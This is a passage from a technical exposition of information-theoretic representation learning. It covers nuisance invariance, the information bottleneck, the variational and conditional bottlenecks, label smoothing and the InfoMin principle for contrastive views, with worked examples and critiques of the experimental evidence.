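I(Z;Y|N) = I(Z,N;Y) − I(N;Y) = I(Z,N;Y) ≥ I(Z;Y).

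Third, combining the two lines and using I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) for a sufficient representation gives

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is again the remainder, I(X;Z|Y). If the label is a function of the input, a minimal representation has zero remainder and so has no information about any nuisance, including those not specified in advance. The bound also covers nearly minimal representations, since a remainder of k bits allows at most k bits of information about all nuisances together.

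Achille and Soatto show that the bound is nearly tight. For a discrete label, there is a nuisance N, independent of Y, such that Y and N together determine the input. For that nuisance, I(Z;N) falls short of the bound by at most H(Y|X), the label noise. In the noiseless running example, N consists of the random bits and the position of A within its half (the remainder after dividing A by 4). Z = A has 2 bits of information about this nuisance, equal to the bound of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Because the gap is zero for noiseless labels, the converse also holds, and a sufficient representation that is invariant to every nuisance must be minimal.

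Achille and Soatto show that a bottleneck between layers can bring a network's representation closer to minimal. Let Z₁ be one layer's output and Z₂ a later layer's, computed from Z₁. Z₂ can have no more information about the input X than it has about Z₁, so if the connection between the layers is narrow or noisy enough that I(Z₁;Z₂) < I(X;Z₁), then I(X;Z₂) < I(X;Z₁). If Z₂ is still sufficient, it is closer to minimal than Z₁, and the bound on its information about nuisances is tighter. Z₂ may not be sufficient, though, because a narrow layer can also lose information about the label.

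None of this applies to features that predict the label in the training data, such as a background that usually appears with one class, because they are not independent of the label.

### Nuisances that a minimal representation keeps

With noisy labels, the bound no longer guarantees invariance. For the posterior in the running example, it allows up to 2 − 0.405 = 1.595 bits of information about a nuisance. The parity of A is a nuisance because on its own it has no information about the label, but η(X) determines it completely, since the values 0.1 and 0.9 occur only for odd A, and 0.2 and 0.8 only for even A. The minimal sufficient representation therefore has one bit of information about this nuisance, as does every other sufficient representation.

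Blur in photographs can have the same effect. Suppose wolves and dogs are equally common, and blur is equally common in photographs of each but makes them harder to tell apart. Blur then does not indicate which animal a photograph shows, but it moves a well-calibrated forecast towards even odds, so the forecast contains information about the blur. A representation that is sufficient for log loss has to preserve how certain the label is, and nuisances often affect that certainty.

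Minimality still provides a weaker guarantee, which is that no sufficient representation has less information about any nuisance than a minimal one does. Achille and Soatto call a representation with this property "maximally insensitive" when strict invariance is impossible. Every sufficient representation determines η(X), so its information about a nuisance N is at least I(η(X);N). A minimal one depends on the input only through η(X), so its information is at most I(η(X);N). This minimum is zero for the random bits U and one bit for parity.

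A similar argument gives a sharper bound for sufficient representations that are not minimal. Since Z determines η(X), the chain rule splits I(Z;N) into I(η(X);N) and I(Z;N|η(X)). The second part cannot exceed I(X;Z|η(X)), which equals I(X;Z) − H(η(X)). Hence

I(η(X);N) ≤ I(Z;N) ≤ I(η(X);N) + I(X;Z) − H(η(X)).

For Z = A and the nuisance U, the upper limit is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 bit, compared with 2.595 bits from the earlier bound and a true value of zero. Reducing I(X;Z) to its minimum removes all and only the nuisances that are independent of the posterior.

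A representation that also removes parity is no longer sufficient for log loss. Recording only whether A is at least 4 removes the full bit of information about this nuisance, but also loses 0.014 bits of information about the label.

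## The trade-off between sufficiency and minimality

In the running example, a sufficient representation needs at least 2 bits of information about the input. A representation limited to 1 bit must lose some information about the label, and the goal is to lose as little as possible. For each limit r, the information curve F(r) gives the largest I(Z;Y) that any representation with I(X;Z) ≤ r can achieve.

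F reaches its maximum, I(X;Y), only when r is at least H(η(X)), the minimum for a sufficient representation. F is also concave, so each extra bit about the input adds at most as much information about the label as the bit before it. Concavity follows from mixing two representations. If Z uses one with probability t and the other with probability 1 − t, and records which was used, then I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) are both weighted averages of the original values, so the curve never lies below a line segment joining two of its points. Because F is concave and never decreases, it must keep rising until it reaches its maximum. I(X;Z) can therefore be reduced to H(η(X)) without losing information about the label, but any further reduction loses some.

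The representations from the running example can be placed on the plane of I(X;Z) against I(Z;Y), in bits:

| Representation | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class bit (whether A is at least 4) | 1 | 0.390 | Very slightly below the curve |
| η(X) | 2 | 0.405 | Where the curve levels off |
| A | 3 | 0.405 | On the flat part |
| X | 19 | 0.405 | On the flat part |

The first bit adds 0.390 bits of information about the label, the second adds roughly 0.014, and the other 17 add none. A proposed representation need not lie on the optimal curve. A and X reach the maximum but use more information than necessary.

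Nikolaou measures this waste as a representation's horizontal distance from the curve, which is I(X;Z) minus the least information about the input that a representation needs to do equally well. This "excess complexity" is 1 bit for A, 17 bits for X, and practically zero for the class bit. It is never negative, unlike the formula in the previous section, which gave −0.985 bits for the class bit. Nikolaou defines a similar curve for every loss, ending at the floor for that loss.

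### The bottleneck objective

Tishby and colleagues search for points on the curve by minimising

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

over all ways of computing Z from X. The weight β is an exchange rate: one more bit about the label is worth up to β more bits about the input. At the optimum the slope of the curve is 1/β, so a larger β leads to a flatter part of the curve, further to the right. With β = 0 the best representation is a constant, and as β grows without limit the solution approaches sufficiency. Many later papers put the weight on I(X;Z) instead, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.

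Tavakoli and Bose (2026) show in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* that β must exceed 1 for the solution to retain anything. The data processing inequality gives I(X;Z) ≥ I(Z;Y), so for β ≤ 1 the objective is at least (1 − β) I(Z;Y), which is never negative. A constant representation achieves zero and is therefore optimal.

For finite sets of inputs and labels, Tishby and colleagues derive three equations that an optimal representation must satisfy. With the divergence D measured in bits, they are

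p(z|x) = p(z) 2^(−β D(η(x) ‖ η_z)) / N(x),

p(z) = Σ p(x) p(z|x), summed over x,

η_z = Σ p(x|z) η(x), summed over x,

where N(x) makes the probabilities for each input add up to 1. The first equation assigns inputs to values of Z. An input is more likely to receive a value z if z is common and if the label probabilities given z are close to the input's own. The second equation works out how common each value is, and the third sets its label probabilities to the average over the inputs assigned to it.

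Each equation depends on the others, so Tishby and colleagues solve them by iteration:

1. Choose the number of values of Z and a starting guess for p(z) and η_z.
2. Use the first equation to assign every input to the values of Z.
3. Recompute p(z) from the assignments.
4. Recompute η_z from the assignments, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

No step can make the objective worse, and the procedure converges. But the objective is convex in each of the three distributions separately, not in all three together, so different starting guesses can lead to different solutions, some of them suboptimal. The method also needs the joint distribution of X and Y.

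The distortion measure, D(η(x) ‖ η_z), follows from the derivation. In classical lossy compression, an engineer has to choose a measure in advance, such as squared error between the original and reconstructed signal, and that choice determines which features matter. Here the joint distribution of inputs and labels determines the distortion measure.

### The optimal curve in the running example

Solving the equations for the running example gives these points:

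| β | I(X;Z) in bits | I(Z;Y) in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.753 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.385 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.390 |
| No limit | 2 | 0.405 |

At β = 5, the optimal Z has two values, "high" and "low", and resembles a noisy class bit. Inputs with a posterior of 0.9 receive the value "low" with probability 0.001, and inputs with a posterior of 0.8 receive it with probability 0.006. The noise is greater where a mistake loses less information about the label. Compared with the exact class bit, Z keeps 0.031 fewer bits about the input and 0.005 fewer about the label. This is a net improvement because, at β = 5, one bit about the label counts as much as five bits about the input.

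The optimal representation begins to use parity only when β exceeds about 50, because this second bit adds so little information about the target. Tishby and colleagues describe such thresholds as phase transitions, in which the representation splits into more distinct values as β rises.

The equations also show why the class bit falls short of the curve. The factor 2^(−βD) is never zero when the divergence is finite, so an optimal representation at a finite β gives every input some chance of receiving each value of Z. The class bit assigns inputs with certainty, so it cannot be optimal. For the same reason, no finite β gives exactly η(X) in this example. The class bit's shortfall is far less than a billionth of a bit, because the optimal noise is almost zero at the relevant values of β.

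### Sufficiency first, compression afterwards

In the equations, an input affects its assignment only through its posterior η(x). An encoder can therefore compute η(X) first, compress the result, and still reach every point on the curve. Tavakoli and Bose prove that the same holds for every sufficient representation U. Given any Z, they construct a replacement that depends only on U by averaging the assignment probabilities p(z|x) over all inputs with the same U. Those inputs have the same posterior, so the replacement has as much information about the label as Z, and it has no more information about the input.

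If U loses ε = I(X;Y|U) bits of information about the label, some points on the curve cannot be reached. For a finite set of inputs, Tavakoli and Bose show that the worst loss in the objective, with the weight placed on I(X;Z), is at least ε. Their upper bound on this loss shrinks roughly as √ε log(1/ε), which is slower than ε when ε is small.

The separation is especially clear when X and Y are jointly Gaussian. The optimal representation is then a set of weighted sums of the input with added noise. The directions of these sums do not depend on β, which only sets how large each sum is relative to the noise. A direction whose correlation with its counterpart in Y is ρ is included when β exceeds 1/ρ², so a direction with a correlation of 0.5 is included when β exceeds 4.

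### When the label is a function of the input

The objective works poorly when the input determines the label exactly. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2019), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, analyse this case. I(Z;Y) can exceed neither I(X;Z) nor H(Y), and here both limits are attainable, so

F(r) = r for r up to H(Y), and F(r) = H(Y) beyond that.

The curve is a straight line with slope 1 followed by a flat line. On the sloping part, the objective equals (1 − β) I(Z;Y). Its minimum is at the origin for β < 1 and at the corner, where Z has exactly H(Y) bits, for β > 1. At β = 1, all points on the slope give the same value. Varying β therefore never singles out a point in between, which is what a designer who wants more compression would be looking for.

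Changing the objective can solve this problem, and Kolchinsky and colleagues propose a functional that recovers the curve in all cases. One way to change it is to square the information about the input. On the slope, the objective I(X;Z)² − β I(Z;Y) becomes r² − βr, which has its minimum at r = β/2, so each β between 0 and 2H(Y) selects a different point.

But the points on the slope may be of little interest. Suppose Z equals the label with probability t and is otherwise blank, with the choice made independently of the input. Then I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) both equal tH(Y), and varying t from 0 to 1 covers the whole slope. This representation does not reflect which distinctions matter most. For photographs of ten kinds of animal, one might hope that stronger compression would merge dogs with wolves before merging dogs with birds. The objective does not favor that solution over randomly deleting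 the label.

Kolchinsky and colleagues find that the same problems occur approximately when the label is almost a function of the input. The running example is noisier but shows a milder form of them, since raising β from 5 to 50 changes the information the solution keeps about the input by only 0.03 bits. The problems also affect training data from a noisy task if each input occurs only once, because such a sample shows no label noise.

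### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2017) introduced the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which replaces I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) with bounds that can be optimised by training a neural network. It uses a noisy encoder p(z|x), a prediction head q(y|z), and a reference distribution r(z) that does not depend on the input.

The head's average log loss is

−E log q(Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) + E D(η_Z ‖ q(·|Z)).

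The last term is never negative, so the log loss is at least H(Y|Z), and H(Y) minus the log loss is a lower bound on I(Z;Y). For the information about the input, the identity is

E D(p(z|X) ‖ r) = I(X;Z) + D(p(z) ‖ r),

so the average divergence between the encoder's output and the reference distribution is an upper bound on I(X;Z). Combining them gives the training loss

L = −E log q(Y|Z) + (1/β) E D(p(z|X) ‖ r).

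Apart from the constant H(Y), L is the bottleneck objective divided by β, plus two non-negative errors. Tavakoli and Bose note that L equals the exact objective only if the head gives the true label probabilities for each Z and r is the true overall distribution of Z.

The bounds hold for any head and any reference distribution r, but they require an encoder whose density the network can evaluate. A common choice is a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² the network computes for each input. If r is a standard normal distribution, each coordinate adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats to the penalty. The bounds use averages over the data distribution, but training uses averages over a sample, so a low training loss is not a guaranteed bound for new data.

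A fixed reference distribution can also distort what the network learns. When the classes form separate clusters, the overall distribution of Z has several peaks, and a single normal distribution cannot match it. The network can then reduce the penalty by moving the clusters together, even if that does not remove irrelevant information.

The form of the noise matters too. Tavakoli and Bose consider an input of two random signs, where the label is their product, flipped with probability 0.1. For any β above 1.56, the optimal way to compress the product is to flip it with a probability that depends on β. Adding normally distributed noise instead is always strictly worse, whatever the noise level. Since the product is a sufficient representation, this gap comes from the encoder family and not from information lost before the noise is added.

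Their experiments compare VIB networks with a two-stage method on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. In the two-stage method, they train a classifier without a compression penalty, freeze it, and then train a small noisy compressor and a new head on its output for each of eight values of β. For VIB, they train a complete network for each value. Averaged over datasets and values of β, the two-stage method is 65.6% accurate, compared with 57.3% for VIB, and takes 7.7 times fewer arithmetic operations to train. Most of the difference in accuracy comes from strong compression, where the VIB networks collapse. Poor VIB accuracy at strong compression can therefore result from failed training as well as from the compression itself.

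### The conditional entropy bottleneck

Fischer replaces the penalty on I(X;Z) with one on the remainder I(X;Z|Y). His conditional entropy bottleneck minimises

I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Z;Y).

At first sight this is more selective, because the penalty no longer applies to information about the label. But substituting I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) into the original objective gives

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z|Y) − (β − 1) I(Z;Y).

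Fischer points out that the two objectives are identical when γ = β − 1. They trace the same curve and have the same solutions, so the conditional penalty brings no benefit with exact optimisation.

The practical difference is in the bound. Fischer introduces a "backward encoder" b(z|y), which predicts the representation from the label. Since Z depends on the label only through the input,

E log [p(Z|X) / b(Z|Y)] = I(X;Z|Y) + E D(p(z|Y) ‖ b(z|Y)).

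The left-hand side is an upper bound on the remainder, and it is exact if b matches the distribution of Z within each class. The training loss combines this bound with the log loss of an ordinary prediction head, weighted by γ. Training requires labels, but the encoder and head can make predictions without them.

Each class now has its own reference distribution, so the penalty does not push different classes towards a common centre. Fischer expects a looser approximation from an otherwise equivalent VIB, whose reference distribution receives information about the label only through the encoder. The strength of this argument about approximation depends on the families of distributions that the designer chooses. A VIB with a flexible mixture as its reference distribution could remove much of the difference.

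Fischer recommends γ = 1 for data in which the input determines the label, and expects smaller values to retain too little information. But every positive γ corresponds to β > 1, and on such data the exact objective has its optimum at the same corner for every β > 1. If changing γ affects a network trained on such data, the cause must be the bounds, the limits of the model or the optimisation. With noisy labels γ does matter, and γ = 1 can be far too small. In the running example, γ = 1 corresponds to β = 2, where the best representation is a constant.

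Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, apply a conditional penalty to spiking networks, whose units communicate through discrete pulses. They argue that penalising I(X;Z) may suppress useful information that a penalty on I(X;Z|Y) would spare. They give each class a normal reference distribution with its own learned mean and variance. But by the identity above, their objective at its default setting is the ordinary bottleneck with β = 3.5. Any advantage over an ordinary bottleneck at that β must come from the class-specific reference distributions and their effect on training.

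The conditional method has only a small advantage under random noise. On three image datasets with three types of noise at two strengths, it was the most accurate in 15 of 18 comparisons, but it always led the best alternative by less than one percentage point. The gains were much larger against adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to cause an error. Under one such attack on CIFAR-10, the method was 47.6% accurate, compared with 0.8% for a standard spiking network, though its accuracy on unaltered images was lower (89.7% compared with 92.9%). Zha and colleagues did not test other bottleneck methods against these attacks, so we cannot tell whether the conditional form was responsible for the gains.

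### Label smoothing as a bottleneck

Label smoothing is a common training technique that replaces each hard label with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution over the classes. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the target is 1 − α + α/K for the labelled class and α/K for every other class. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, shows that label smoothing produces optimal bottleneck solutions on the training data if no input occurs with two different labels and the model is flexible enough to output any set of probabilities for each training input.

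Kudo takes Z to be a class drawn at random from the model's output probabilities. Under the two conditions, the model that minimises the smoothed loss outputs exactly the target probabilities. The distribution of Z then depends on the input only through its label, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0 and I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y). This places Z on the sloping part of the deterministic curve. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves Z from the corner to the origin, through all the points that varying β cannot single out. With two equally common classes and α = 0.1, for example, the model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.95, and I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) both equal 1 − h(0.05) = 0.714 bits.

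The label smoothing loss also resembles that of a VIB in which Z is the predicted class and the reference distribution is uniform. Kudo gets from the VIB loss to label smoothing by moving the average over Z inside the logarithm and reversing the direction of the divergence. Networks he trained on CIFAR-10 and Flowers-102 fell on the predicted line for α from 0 to 0.9.

Label smoothing differs less from the trivial solutions than Kudo suggests. Kudo argues that it avoids them because it specifies how to compress, but drawing Z from the smoothed probabilities keeps the label with probability 1 − α and otherwise picks a random class, which is close to replacing the label with a blank. The result also applies only to the randomly drawn class. The full list of output probabilities still identifies the label exactly for every α below 1, so it retains all H(Y) bits. A user who reads the probabilities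 or takes the most probable class does not receive the compressed variable.

Label smoothing can fall short of the best trade-off when inputs have conflicting labels. Kudo tests this on CIFAR-10H, which contains several people's labels for each of 10,000 images. He optimises the output probabilities for each image directly and finds representations that hold more information about the label than label smoothing does, for the same amount of information about the input. He suggests this is because uniform smoothing treats all wrong classes alike, although people confuse some classes more often than others.

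Kudo also looks for compression inside the network, using CIFAR-10 images partly covered by handwritten digits. The digit is a nuisance because it is unrelated to the image's class. A new classifier trained on the network's last hidden layer was worse at identifying the digit when the network had been trained with label smoothing, though smoothing did not noticeably improve accuracy on the original task. This effect does not follow from the theorem because, as Kudo acknowledges, a network could in principle compress its output while keeping redundant information in its hidden layers.

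## The InfoMin principle for choosing views

The bottleneck methods in the previous section compress a representation of fixed data and need labels during training. Contrastive training uses no labels, and the designer can instead choose the views. Tian and colleagues ask which views would lead an encoder to learn the minimal sufficient representation for a task the designer knows in advance.

Their definitions for the encoder put the second view in the place of the label. Let Z₁ be the representation that an encoder computes from v1. The encoder is sufficient if

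I(Z₁;v2) = I(v1;v2),

which is equivalent to v1 ⊥ v2 | Z₁. A sufficient encoder is minimal if no other sufficient encoder has a smaller I(Z₁;v1). The definitions for the encoder of v2 are the same with the views exchanged. Neither condition mentions Y, so an encoder can satisfy both and still be useless for the task.

The InfoMin proposition connects the views to the task. It assumes minimal sufficient encoders and states that the optimal views for a label Y are those that

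minimise I(v1;v2) subject to I(v1;Y) = I(v2;Y) = I(X;Y).

An encoder trained on these views then produces a minimal sufficient representation for Y. The constraint requires each view to be sufficient for the label on its own, and the minimisation removes everything else the two views share. A view may still contain a lot of irrelevant detail, as long as the other view does not share it. In the running example, if v1 has the first eight random bits of U and v2 has the last eight, a minimal sufficient encoder drops all of them.

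### Three regimes

Tian and colleagues distinguish three regimes by comparing what the views share with what the input says about the label:

| Regime | Condition | Expected effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | I(v1;v2) < I(X;Y) | The representation lacks information that the task needs |
| Sweet spot | I(v1;v2) = I(v1;Y) = I(v2;Y) = I(X;Y) | The views share all the task's information and nothing else |
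| Excess noise | I(v1;v2) > I(X;Y) | The representation also keeps irrelevant information, which can worsen generalisation |

*Understanding View Selection for Contrastive Learning* (Tian and Sun, 2020) illustrates the regimes with pairs of patches from a photograph of a panda. If the patches are too similar, low-level colour and texture are enough to match them. If they have too little in common, nothing identifies them as parts of the same picture. Patches that show different parts of the panda fall between these extremes, and matching them requires something closer to recognising the animal.

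The regimes imply that accuracy should first rise and then fall as the views share less information, tracing an upside-down U. This applies to the best views at each level of sharing, since two views can also share a lot of information that is irrelevant to the label.

The two sides of the curve also have different causes. When the constraint holds, excess sharing does not make a sufficient encoder lose any information about the label. Both views determine the posterior η(X), so it is part of the information they share, and a sufficient encoder must keep it. If accuracy falls in the excess regime, either the trained encoder is not sufficient or the prediction head generalises worse from limited labels.

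### Why ideal views are independent given the label

The sweet spot follows from the chain rule. Both views come from the same input X, so together they cannot have more than I(X;Y) bits of information about the label. Under the constraint, v1 already has all of it, and v2 has nothing to add:

I(v2;Y|v1) = 0.

The information that v1 and Y jointly hold about v2 can be split in either order:

I(v1;v2) + I(v2;Y|v1) = I(v2;Y) + I(v1;v2|Y).

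The second term on the left is zero and I(v2;Y) = I(X;Y), which leaves

I(v1;v2) = I(X;Y) + I(v1;v2|Y).

Any views that meet the constraint therefore share at least I(X;Y) bits. They share exactly that amount when v1 ⊥ v2 | Y, meaning that once the label is known, one view gives no further information about the other. In the noiseless version of the running example, where the label indicates whether A is at least 4, suppose each view contains the label and a different half of the random bits. The views then share 1 bit, which equals I(X;Y). If both also contain the parity of A, they share 2 bits, one more than the minimum.

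### Noisy labels put the sweet spot out of reach

The appendix of Tian and colleagues proves the lower bound and then treats it as attained. With noisy labels, it usually cannot be. Each view has to be sufficient, so each determines η(X), and the views have at least the posterior in common:

I(v1;v2) ≥ H(η(X)).

This is the floor on sufficient representations from the section on minimality, now applied to pairs of views. It exceeds I(X;Y) by H(η(X)|Y), which is zero only if the label determines the posterior. In the running example, the sweet spot is at 0.405 bits, but no permitted pair of views shares less than 2 bits:

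| v1 | v2 | Shared information (bits) | Information each view has about Y (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U | U | 16 | 0 |
| Whether A is at least 4 | Whether A is at least 4 | 1 | 0.390 |
| η(X) and the first half of U | η(X) and the second half of U | 2 | 0.405 |
| A | A | 3 | 0.405 |
| X | X | 19 | 0.405 |

All five pairs share more than 0.405 bits, so they all fall in the excess regime under the original thresholds. But the second pair has lost some information about the label, and the third is optimal.

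The proposition itself survives with a corrected minimum. If both views determine η(X), then

I(v1;v2) = H(η(X)) + I(v1;v2|η(X)).

When the posterior η(X) has finite entropy, the best views are those that are independent given η(X), rather than given the label. A minimal sufficient encoder trained on them keeps only η(X), as the proposition guarantees. When the posterior varies continuously, every permitted pair of views has infinite mutual information, so minimising it cannot rank them.

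This floor does not apply to views taken from two different inputs. In *Towards a Rigorous Analysis of Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) re-examine the InfoMin principle among other uses of mutual information. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) credits Lee and colleagues with a method that pairs different images of the same class. Such images share only their class, the paper explains, so I(v1;v2) equals the entropy of the class label if the class is easy to decode from an image.

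When labels are noisy, two views paired by label can share far fewer bits than a sufficient encoder has to keep. Suppose we draw two inputs of the running example independently from those with the same label. They share only 0.191 bits, less than half of I(X;Y). But the probability of each possible v2 is a mixture of its probabilities under the two labels, weighted by the posterior of the label given v1. A sufficient encoder therefore still has to keep the whole posterior, which takes 2 bits. Pairing by label also requires a label for every training image, which contrastive learning is meant to avoid.

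### The same conditions in natural latents

A similar pair of conditions appears in work on when two agents with different internal models can translate each other's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observed variables and a latent variable, meaning one that a model uses to explain them. The latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: the observed variables are independent given the latent.
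- Redundancy: each observed variable alone determines the latent.

For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent for two distant parts of the gas. Either part is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one part gives no further information about the other.

If the two views are the observed variables and labels are noiseless, the conditions for Y to be a natural latent are exactly those for InfoMin's sweet spot. Redundancy means that each view has all the information about the label, and mediation means that v1 ⊥ v2 | Y. With noisy labels, no view determines Y, so redundancy fails for the label. At the corrected optimum, the posterior η(X) is a natural latent instead.

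Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is determined by every other mediating variable, which makes it minimal among mediators. They also show that an exact natural latent often does not exist, because it requires some function of the first variable always to equal some function of the second, with the two variables independent given that common value. They take the observed variables as given and look for a latent. In their work on InfoMin, Tian and colleagues instead take the label as given and look for views that would make it a natural latent.

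### Patches, colours and blur

Tian and colleagues tested the predicted curve by changing only the views between training runs. They used the InfoNCE estimate, log N − L, as a stand-in for I(v1;v2), and judged each representation by the accuracy of a new head, usually linear, on the frozen encoder.

In one experiment, the views were two 64 × 64 pixel patches from the same high-resolution photograph. The second patch was offset from the first by d pixels along both axes, with d between 64 and 384. As d increased, the InfoNCE estimate fell, while accuracy on the STL-10 and CIFAR-10 image datasets rose and then fell, peaking at d = 128 on both.

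A second experiment split the colour channels of STL-10 images into two views, such as red against green and blue, or brightness against two channels of colour difference. Colour spaces with lower estimated mutual information between the views had better results in classification and in segmentation, the task of assigning each pixel to an object or surface. Performance did not decline at the lowest estimates, so these colour spaces showed only one side of the curve.

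The third experiment is less often mentioned but more informative about the theory. One view was a blurred copy of the image, and the other was the fine detail that the blur had removed. The estimate of shared information was highest at a blur strength of 0.7. Weaker blur lowered both the estimate and accuracy. Stronger blur also lowered the estimate, but accuracy rose until the strength reached 1.0 and then fell. Two pairs of views can therefore have the same estimate but very different accuracy. Tian and colleagues conclude that it also matters which information the views share, as the constraint in their proposition implies.

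### When one shared factor displaces another

Tian and colleagues built a dataset called Colorful Moving-MNIST to control exactly what the views share. In it, a handwritten digit moves across a photograph. The first view was a sequence of ten frames, and the second was a single later image. This image agreed with the sequence in some of three factors (the digit, its position and the background) and differed at random in the others. They trained a linear head for each of three tasks.

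| Factors that the views share | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| None (network trained on labels) | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

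Performance on each task is best when the views share the factor that task predicts, so the best views depend on the task. The error on digit classification is 16.8% when the views share only the digit, but it rises to 88.2% when they also share the background, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits.

This supports the advice to remove irrelevant shared information, but for a slightly different reason from the one the proposition gives. The digit is still shared, so a sufficient encoder would have to keep it, and a linear head should have some chance of finding it. The trained encoder was evidently not sufficient, or at least did not keep the digit in a usable form. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background carries more bits and provides a shortcut.

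The batch size makes this explanation plausible. With 128 examples per batch, the InfoNCE estimate could not exceed 7 bits. If nearly every example in a batch has a different background, the background alone identifies the right partner almost every time, and the loss falls close to zero, so learning the digit as well would hardly reduce it. The excess information does harm because it lets the encoder solve the training task without learning the relevant information.

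Sharing position as well as the digit slightly lowered the digit error, from 16.8% to 14.5%. This result does not fit the simplest version of the InfoMin principle, under which the views should not share position because it is irrelevant to identifying the digit.

### Views that a network learns

Tian and colleagues also trained a network to construct the views. It transformed each pixel's three colour values into three new ones, which they split into a one-channel view and a two-channel view. The network learned to lower the InfoNCE estimate between the views, while two encoders learned to raise it. The transformation was invertible, so the two views together kept the entire image.

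However, invertibility does not ensure that each view has the information about the label. In most cases, the network reduced the shared information too far, and repeated runs with the same settings gave very different results. A semi-supervised version therefore added a classifier for each view and trained the network to keep the label predictable from both. A third version kept the classifiers but dropped the term that reduces shared information. Contrastive training on the learned views then used no labels.

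| How the views were made | Images used to learn the views | Accuracy from RGB | Accuracy from YDbDr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original channels | None | 81.5% | 86.6% |
| Unsupervised | 100,000 unlabelled | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| Supervised only | 5,000 labelled | 79.9% | 78.5% |
| Semi-supervised | 105,000, of which 5,000 labelled | 86.0% | 87.0% |

YDbDr is a colour space that separates brightness from colour. The semi-supervised views made from RGB scored 4.5 percentage points higher than the original RGB channels. Tian and colleagues attribute their 6.1-point lead over the supervised version to the reduction in shared information. But the supervised version learned from only 5,000 images instead of 105,000, so the two versions differ in the amount of data as well as the objective.

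The advantage of the learned views nearly vanishes with a better starting point. Starting from YDbDr, which separates brightness from colour, the semi-supervised views gained 0.4 points over the original channels, with reported spreads of 0.3 and 0.2. Simply using the YDbDr channels would have worked about as well, without any labels.

### The ImageNet result

Tian and colleagues' best-known result concerns data augmentation, which alters training images at random. Two altered copies of one image serve as the two views, and stronger alterations should leave less shared information. For single augmentations on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million labelled photographs, accuracy again peaked at an intermediate strength. With random crops, the best minimum size was 20% of the image's area. Using the 8% minimum common in training with labels instead could lower accuracy by more than one percentage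 point.

They then combined random crops, colour changes, blur, a set of random distortions called RandAugment, and a jigsaw shuffle of image pieces. A linear classifier on the resulting representation was 70.1% accurate after 200 epochs (passes through the data) and 73.0% after 800. SimCLR, a leading contrastive method at the time, had reached 69.3% after 1,000 epochs. All these results use the ResNet-50 network architecture.

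The gap of almost four points overstates the contribution of the views. Tian and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 63.6% to 73.0%. Adding the jigsaw shuffle raised it by 2.3 points, and replacing the linear layer on which they computed the contrastive loss with a small two-layer network added 1.4 points. Extending training from 100 to 800 epochs added 5.7 points.

MoCo v2 is a better comparison than SimCLR because it also uses the two-layer network and has results for the same training lengths. It reached 67.5% after 200 epochs and 71.1% after 800, so the new augmentations led by 2.6 and 1.9 points. On COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in photographs, the lead was smaller, at 0.5 points (40.6 against 40.1) on the usual precision score after one standard fine-tuning schedule.

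### What the estimates can establish

NeurIPS reviewers of Tian and colleagues' paper pointed out that the InfoNCE estimate is a constant minus the training loss. The curves therefore show how accuracy varies with training loss, and one reviewer thought ordinary underfitting and overfitting might explain their shape. Another noted that computing the estimate requires training a model on the views. Anyone who has trained the model can measure its accuracy on the task directly, so the estimate does not help much in choosing views beforehand. The reviewers still agreed that the work deserved publication, though the meta-review lists limited practical guidance as a weakness.

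Tian and colleagues set the patch distance and the blur themselves, so their experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation alone. Moving the patches apart caused the change in accuracy, but the experiments do not establish that it did so by changing the amount of shared information. Distance also changes which parts of a scene the patches show and how hard they are to match.

The estimate is a poor measure of that amount in any case. Besides the ceiling of log N, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that the InfoNCE estimate is at most

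I − log₂((2^I − 1)/N + 1),

where I is the true mutual information in bits. If two views share 2 bits, for example, the estimate cannot exceed 1.19 bits with 4 candidates or 1.93 bits with 64. It stays below the true value for any finite number of candidates, even when log N is well above that value. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate depends on the network architecture too, which is why they varied only the views within each plot. The order of the points on a plot may still be right, but the positions cannot be read as bits, and no plot can show whether its peak lies at I(X;Y) or H(η(X)).

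Ryu and colleagues also test whether more accurate estimates of mutual information lead to better representations. The InfoNCE loss determines the density ratio p(v2|v1)/p(v2) only up to a factor that may depend on one of the views. Their loss removes this ambiguity by allowing for the case where none of the candidates is the true partner. It estimates mutual information much more accurately, but representations trained with it do no better on later tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning helps because it learns the structure of the density ratio, not because it estimates mutual information accurately. This result doesn't contradict the InfoMin proposition, which concerns the information the views actually share, but it removes one reason for treating the estimate as the cause of good performance.

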